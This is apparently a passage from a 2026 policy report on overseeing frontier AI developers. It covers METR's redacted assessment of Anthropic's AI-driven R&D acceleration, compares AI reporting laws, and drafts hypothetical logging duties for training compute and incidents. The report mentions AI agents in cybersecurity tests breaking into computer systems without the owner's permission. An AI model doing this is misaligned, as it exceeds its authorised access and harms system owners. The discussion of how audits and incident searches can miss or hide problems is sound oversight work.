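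METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applied to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which combines scores from many tests. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. Its central estimate was that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

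The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less specialised for tests than its competitors' models. Many of the tests are also becoming too easy to show differences between the best models.

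The internal data clearly helped. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one sudden jump and no lasting acceleration. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Still, the index measures performance on tests, which, like a laboratory figure for fuel consumption, may not match performance in ordinary use. METR was unsure how closely the two were related.

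METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but was much less certain of this. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

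This concern is legitimate because a full account of how a company improved its methods could help competitors improve theirs. But outsiders cannot check whether each redaction was necessary. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and to list the kinds of evidence involved, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny notes that METR admits the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

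Anthropic also narrowed the assessment while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached any conclusion. METR therefore did not complete its planned check of the company's published figure of 6 percent for safety research.

Two versions of one Anthropic report show how much an outside reader can add. The public version, from August 2026, described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and stated that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

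The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

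### Research computing as another explanation

Soon after METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, Tadepalli (2026) objected in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that faster researchers are of limited use without more chips to test their ideas. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power as well.

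Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is the computing used for research:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Suppose AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles its research computing. The extra labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra computing multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37, so together they double it. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain and computing for 45 percent. Dividing METR's 80 percent in the same proportions gives 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for computing.

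The computing that researchers use for experiments can grow faster than the computing used to train a finished model, so METR's finding about training compute does not resolve this objection.

However, Tadepalli's calculation assumes that Anthropic increased its research computing in line with the gain from AI. The company's total spending on computing only weakly supports this. You reports that this spending has roughly quadrupled each year from $433 million in 2023. It was therefore already growing quickly before October 2025, and its growth does not by itself explain why progress sped up after that date.

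The two explanations also overlap. If Anthropic bought more research chips because AI had made them more useful, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips. AI could then be the original cause of most of the acceleration, even though computing supplied nearly half of it. Tadepalli argues that his result supports laws that restrict research computing, because they would slow progress even if AI systems kept improving as researchers. Testing his argument would require a log of how much computing Anthropic gave its researchers before and after October 2025.

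### Comparing the auditors in Gujarat with METR

METR's position at Anthropic resembled the ordinary audit system in Gujarat in some ways and the reformed one in others:

| Question | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, experiment | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the checker? | The plant | The researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors; Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
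| What could the checker see? | Pollution samples it took itself | The same | Interviews and data that Anthropic supplied |
| Who received the findings? | The plant and the regulator | The same | The public, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Did anyone repeat the work? | Rarely | Yes, for a random fifth of readings | Outsiders could not, because of the redactions |

METR does not take payment from the companies it assesses, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest found in Gujarat. But it depends on them for access to their models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it. It acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

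METR still published a finding that made Anthropic's August statement look incomplete, and it disclosed the redactions and the cancelled check. An auditor trying to please its client would be unlikely to do this. But one assessment of a willing company is limited evidence about the arrangement as a whole. A company with worse figures could decline to invite an auditor, whereas a plant in Gujarat risked closure if it submitted no audit.

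The biggest practical difference is that an auditor in Gujarat could sample wastewater without relying on the plant's records, while METR worked mainly from records that Anthropic had made. METR could therefore find a bad calculation or a misleading summary more easily than a missing record.

METR's work would also be harder to repeat than a wastewater test. Two laboratories that test the same wastewater should get nearly the same answer, so it was reasonable to pay auditors in Gujarat for matching the second reading. But competent evaluators could honestly disagree about whether AI caused 80 or 44 percent of an acceleration, and if their pay depended on agreeing, they would have a reason to guess each other's answers. A second evaluator could more usefully repeat the parts that have a definite answer, for example by rerunning a random selection of the tests behind the capability index.

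A second evaluator would need to see the unredacted evidence, but the public would not. Chan and colleagues' proposal for confidential reporting would let a government see the evidence without revealing it to competitors. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's blunter suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The company's own plan to bring in several organisations could also help if at least two of them examined the same records separately and Anthropic could not remove their disagreements from the published results.

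## What AI reporting laws require firms to measure, and what they could require

METR could examine only the records that Anthropic had kept, and no AI law specified in detail what those records had to contain. The main AI laws define quantities such as training compute and serious incidents, but they largely let each developer decide how to obtain the numbers.

### Four sets of rules compared

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply to developers, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. An earlier federal scheme never took effect. President Biden ordered it in October 2023, and the Commerce Department published a draft rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

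| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US order (2023) and draft rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Training compute, energy use, serious incidents | Training compute, critical safety incidents | Training compute, safety incidents | Training compute, capacity of computing clusters |
| Unit | FLOP; no fixed unit for energy; one report per incident | Operations; one report per incident | Operations; one report per incident | Operations; operations per second |
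| Binding method | None | None | None | None |
| Instruments and records | No instruments; developers document each model and keep track of incidents | No instruments; developers keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years | No instruments | No instruments |
| Verification | The Commission can request information and evaluate models | No compulsory audit | A new state office assesses developers; no compulsory audit | The government could ask follow-up questions |
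| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $10,000 or a year in prison, for wilful violations |

Whether the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies depends on training compute, but the law does not include compute in what a developer must publish about a new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. If a developer estimates 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the law's threshold, when the true total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above it, the developer publishes nothing and the state has no figure to check.

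SB 53 requires all developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, but its fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with few sales could fail to report an incident and face no fine under the law. For a company just above the revenue limit, the maximum fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, or 3 percent.

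Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that they made these changes to address opponents' concerns. The final law requires a yearly review of its definitions, the first due by January 2027, in which the state's Department of Technology must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify which models the law covers.

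The American scheme of 2023 included the theoretical peak speed of large computing clusters, which is much easier to verify than training compute. An inspector can count the chips and multiply by the peak speed the manufacturer lists for each one, without knowing how heavily the chips are used. The draft rule would also have required quarterly reports on large training runs that companies planned for the next six months.

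### What applied in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

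The EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems through an amendment called the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The delay covers the logging duty in Article 12, so an employer's screening software did not yet have to keep event logs in late 2026.

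The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the higher-than-expected burden of compliance to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Anyone drafting a measurement duty faces a similar risk, because legislators will probably postpone a deadline that arrives before there is an agreed method.

Federal politicians in the United States have tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 was still in force in late 2026. But Congress could end SB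 53's reporting duties by passing a law that preempts them.

### "Known or estimated" energy consumption

Annex XI of the AI Act lists what a developer must document about a general-purpose model, including its training compute and its "known or estimated" energy consumption. Developers must keep this documentation up to date, but they normally hand it over only when the authorities ask. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

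Governments want energy figures because data centres already use a noticeable share of the world's electricity. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, cites an International Energy Agency estimate of up to 1.5 percent in 2024. The agency expects data centres' demand to double by 2030.

If a developer does not know how much energy a model used, it may estimate the amount from the computing resources used. In the earlier example, 5,000 H100s perform 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that assumes 50 percent utilisation and 1.2 kilowatts per chip would estimate about 6,900 megawatt-hours, while one that assumes 30 percent and 1.6 kilowatts would estimate about 15,400. Both could defend their assumptions, and neither estimate would change if the data centre installed better cooling.

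Even a "known" figure is ambiguous, because Annex XI does not specify where to measure. The chips in this example run for a total of 7.2 million hours. Suppose sensors on the chips record 0.7 kilowatts each, meters on the servers record 1.1 kilowatts per chip, and the building's meter records 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Even if all these readings are accurate, the firm could report energy consumption of 5,040, 7,920 or 10,080 megawatt-hours.

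Developers that sign the code of practice commit to keeping documentation on the standard form in its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025). The form has fields for training energy in megawatt-hours and a description of the method. But if a cloud or hardware company has not supplied essential information, the developer may enter "N/A" for the energy figure. A developer that rents its chips therefore has little reason to require meter readings in its contract.

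*AI, Climate, and Transparency*, a paper on the Act's climate provisions, criticises the Act for lacking a standard method and for omitting the energy used to run a model after training. This energy can exceed the energy used in training. If training takes 10,000 megawatt-hours and answering users takes 50 a day, use overtakes training after 200 days. The paper proposes interpreting the Act to include this energy and recommends measuring cumulative energy use at the server. Unlike a building's meter, a server meter can separate one company's energy use from another's in a shared building. Because it leaves out cooling, the developer should separately report a share of the energy used to cool the building.

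### The power to set a method

The Commission could fix much of this without a new law. Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets it set "measurement and calculation methodologies" for Annex XI, particularly for compute and energy, through delegated acts, which are binding rules that fill in details of a law. The stated aim is "comparable and verifiable documentation", according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*.

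The Commission does not appear to have used this power by late 2026. RTR's *Companion legislation*, an undated page from the Austrian regulator, lists the power and states that the Commission had not yet used any of its delegated powers under the AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 put energy reporting among its "de-prioritised" items. It was unclear whether this ruled out adoption that year.

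In preparation, the Commission ordered a study and asked companies which data they could supply on computing, electricity and hardware, for both training and use. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the results may support a measurement framework and an energy label. In October 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed an inquiry into the subject by encouraging the Commission to meet the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

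The delay on energy also leaves developers without a binding method for measuring compute, because the Commission's guidelines let them choose their own. A delegated act could require every developer to use the same method. It probably could not add compulsory audits or new penalties, because delegated acts may change only non-essential parts of a law.

### Access to models and access to records

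Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, for example when that information is insufficient.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's source code, weights and host computers when evaluating it, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. It can appoint outside experts, and must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but does not choose one, which avoids the main weakness of the ordinary audits in Gujarat.

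These powers are well suited to testing what a model can do, but much less useful for checking how much computation went into training it, because a finished model contains no record of that. The Commission can ask for the training logs, but the developer may not have kept them.

### A measurement duty for training compute

The following duty is hypothetical, and no legislature has proposed it. The last column gives the basis for each part, and "new" marks a part invented for this report.

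| Part | Draft rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and unit | The developer reports FLOP for each model, counting everything that the European guidelines count. It lists failed experiments and parent models separately. | European guidelines; separate list is new |
| Point of measurement | Software logs each job's chips, its start and end times, and the model it helps to build. Activity counters on the chips record utilisation every 15 minutes. | Dean and Larsen's log and the chimney-monitor rule; the combination is new |
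| Accuracy | Before a large run, the developer runs a test job with a known number of operations. The log must show that number to within 5 percent. | Gas tests of chimney monitors; use on chips is new |
| Records | The developer keeps the log until five years after it withdraws the model. | EU time limit for fines; the duty is new |
| Missing data | For hours without a log, the developer enters the run's average speed if the log covers at least 95 percent of chip-hours. It enters the highest hourly speed if coverage is 80 to 95 percent, and the theoretical peak if coverage is lower. | Adapted from the chimney-monitor rule |
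| Independent check | The regulator assigns an auditor and pays from a fund that developers finance. The auditor compares the log with electricity readings and cloud bills. | Gujarat experiment; Erben and colleagues |
| Access | The regulator can search the full log at the developer's premises. | EU access rules; extension to training logs is new |
| Penalty | The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover. A model without an acceptable log counts as above the compute threshold. | AI Act and the Zalando ruling; the combination is new |
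| Start-up period | For the first year, developers must file figures but face no penalty for honest errors. | Acid Rain Program's early monitoring; the details are new |

Developers can use the activity counters to measure utilisation instead of assuming it. The counters show how much of the time a chip's arithmetic units are busy, and Nvidia's monitoring software already reports such figures. Some of that time may be spent repeating earlier work to save memory. The European guidelines exclude this repeated work, so the developer would have to record it separately.

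The developer uses the test job to check the log, as technicians use bottled gas to check a chimney monitor. Multiplying two grids of numbers, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, takes about 2 × 10,000³, or 2 × 10¹², operations by the usual method. A chip that does this a million times performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which takes less than an hour and a half at 400 trillion a second. If the log shows only 1.7 × 10¹⁸, the developer has to fix the logging before starting the main run.

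The missing-data rule matters most near a threshold. Suppose 5,000 H100s run for 60 days at 38 percent utilisation, for a true total of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the log is missing 3 percent of the chip-hours, the developer fills the gap with the average and the total stays the same. If 10 percent are missing, the developer uses the highest hourly utilisation, here 45 percent, and the total rises to 9.9 × 10²⁴. If a quarter are missing, the developer must enter the theoretical peak for those hours, which raises the total to 1.37 × 10²⁵ and puts the model over the EU's threshold.

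The five-year period for keeping records is based on the EU's time limit for imposing fines. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives the Commission five years from a violation to impose a fine. For a continuing violation, the period starts when the violation ends. Steps such as a request for documents restart the period, up to a total of ten years, so a developer under investigation should have to keep its log until the case closes.

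### A measurement duty for incident logs

A duty to measure incidents needs a different design, because a company that searches harder will find more of them. The second draft duty therefore requires companies to measure their search as well as the incidents. A session is one conversation, or one task that an AI agent carries out.

| Part | Draft rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and unit | The developer counts listed events, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without its owner's permission, whether or not anyone suffers harm. It reports events per million sessions. | American crash-reporting rule, which does not ask about causes; the list is new |
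| Point of measurement | Software logs every command that the AI system sends to another program, the response and the model version. | Article 12 of the AI Act; the details are new |
| Accuracy | Each quarter, an auditor adds 200 staged incidents to a copy of the logs. The developer's search must find at least 80 percent of them. | New |
| Records | The developer keeps commands and responses for 18 months, ordinary conversations for 30 days and suspected incidents for five years. | New |
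| Missing data | The developer reports how many sessions have no usable log. If the share exceeds 1 percent in a month, it must explain why. | New |
| Independent check | An auditor assigned by the regulator reads a sample of sessions and compares the developer's list with users' complaints. | Gujarat experiment and the two-list method |
| Access | The regulator can run its own searches on the developer's computers, but needs a court order to copy private conversations. | EU access rules; the restriction is new |
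| Penalty | The regulator can fine a developer for failing to log, search or report, but not for finding many incidents. | New |
| Start-up period | The regulator keeps each company's counts confidential for the first year. | New |

Existing definitions of an incident often require a judgement about causes. The European Commission counts any model malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm, as well as serious cybersecurity breaches. The draft definition would cover all four of Anthropic's break-ins during cybersecurity tests, because it depends only on whether the owner had given permission. It would also cover many trivial events, so companies would still have to report serious harm separately and quickly.

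Firms can use staged incidents to estimate their detection rate, which they can't get from counts of real incidents alone. Suppose company A finds 180 of its 200 staged incidents, or 90 percent, and 45 real ones. Its true total is probably about 45/0.9, or 50. Company B finds 50 of its 200, or 25 percent, and 20 real ones, which suggests a total of 80. Without the test, B would look safer because it found fewer real incidents. B's detection rate is also below the 80 percent standard, so it would have to improve its search.

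With 200 staged incidents, chance alone makes A's detection rate uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. A more serious problem is that staged incidents may be easier to find than real ones, especially if staff learn what the staged ones look like. The estimate of 50 would then be too low. Auditors could reduce this bias by copying the details of real incidents from other companies, but they cannot stage kinds of failure that nobody has yet recognised.

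Reading random sessions cannot replace the staged test when incidents are rare. Anthropic's first search found about one affected run in 23,500. At that rate, an auditor who read 1,000 random runs would have a 4 percent chance of seeing one, and would need to read about 70,000 for a 95 percent chance. Random samples are better for common problems and for checking whether staff wrongly dismissed sessions that the software had flagged.

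The draft sets no default incident count for when logs are missing, because there is no obvious value to use. However, the company can usually get the number of unlogged sessions from its billing records.

### The cost to small developers

For compute, a simple exemption would largely address the reasonable concern that university laboratories and small companies cannot afford auditors and special logs. Suppose the duty begins at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a third of the EU's threshold. Even at peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 would need about 420,000 hours to reach that. A developer whose bills show fewer H100-hours would therefore be exempt without calculating its utilisation. At $2.50 an hour, 420,000 hours would cost about $1 million.

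The exemption should depend on the computing power used in training rather than on revenue, because a developer that can pay for a training run near 10²⁵ FLOP can also afford to log it. SB 53's $500 million revenue limit protects small businesses, but it also exempts a start-up that has raised billions and sold little.

Storing incident logs is also fairly cheap. If a company handles 10 million agent sessions a day and each log takes 200 kilobytes, 18 months of logs fill about 1,100 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, storage costs about $22,000 a month. Searching the logs costs more, although software can screen them first, as Anthropic's did.

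Besides cost, another difficulty is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers without the developer seeing how it is used. A law could require logs from companies that host such models for customers, but not realistically from everyone with a copy, and the draft does not solve this problem.

### Trade secrets

A company's compute log would show competitors which experiments it considered worth running. Even the total for one model could help them work out how efficient its training methods are.

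Regulators can keep the figures confidential. The EU already requires its outside experts to protect sensitive information and have suitable security arrangements. For compute, the regulator could receive the exact total and publish only a range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Under SB 53, a company that removes information from a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years.

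These protections seem adequate for a single total per model, but less so for the full log, which links each job to code and data. The regulator should therefore examine the log at the company's premises and take away only the results. Keeping the log confidential would also mean that only the regulator and its auditors could check it for errors, whereas anyone can check the power-plant data that the EPA publishes.

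### Private conversations and stolen logs

Incident logs can contain medical questions, business plans and other private information. To limit this, the draft has firms keep ordinary conversations for only 30 days and focuses on the commands that AI agents send to other programs. A record that an agent deleted 400 files is often enough to identify an incident without the conversation that led to it.

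This does not work for harmful advice, because the conversation is the only evidence. Removing names may not help much, since a detailed account of someone's illness can identify them. If a person follows bad medical advice and becomes ill two months later, the company will already have deleted the conversation unless its software flagged it or the user complained. Keeping every conversation for years would help companies find more of these cases but would greatly reduce users' privacy. No technical measure removes this conflict, so a legislature has to decide whether finding these cases or protecting privacy matters more.

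The logs would also be valuable to thieves because they would hold private information about many people and examples of how to make AI systems misbehave. Companies can encrypt the logs, store them in separate places and restrict who reads them. They can also send the regulator a daily "hash", a short code calculated from the logs' contents. If anyone later altered the logs, their hash would change, so the regulator could detect tampering without holding a second copy that thieves could steal.

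Deleting logs sooner reduces what a thief can take, but it can also destroy evidence of incidents discovered months later, as Anthropic's January break-in was. The EU's access rules add a smaller risk. The Commission can require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's own access, which keeps the developer from monitoring an investigation into itself. But if someone stole the Commission's access credentials, the developer might have no record of what the thief did, so a third party should keep that record.

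### A measure that stops tracking risk

A law may require firms to measure a quantity accurately even after it has stopped being relevant. Training compute is already a weaker guide to capability than it was, so Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the compute threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold, while California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power.

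If a developer records the computation used for the main training run, synthetic data and failed experiments separately, a regulator can later change what counts and recalculate old totals. This isn't possible if the developer records only a single total. This is why, under the draft, developers would report excluded computation as well as computation that counts.

Even if a firm's records are accurate, a more efficient training method can bring a dangerous model below the threshold, because the measured quantity no longer tracks risk. Lowering the threshold helps only if regulators already know the new method's effect, which requires testing the models themselves.

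The law could make the compute duty expire after perhaps three years unless the regulator published evidence that compute still helped identify the most capable models. Developers could then stop logging a number that nobody used. But they would also know when to lobby against renewal, so the duty to keep incident logs should not expire at the same time.
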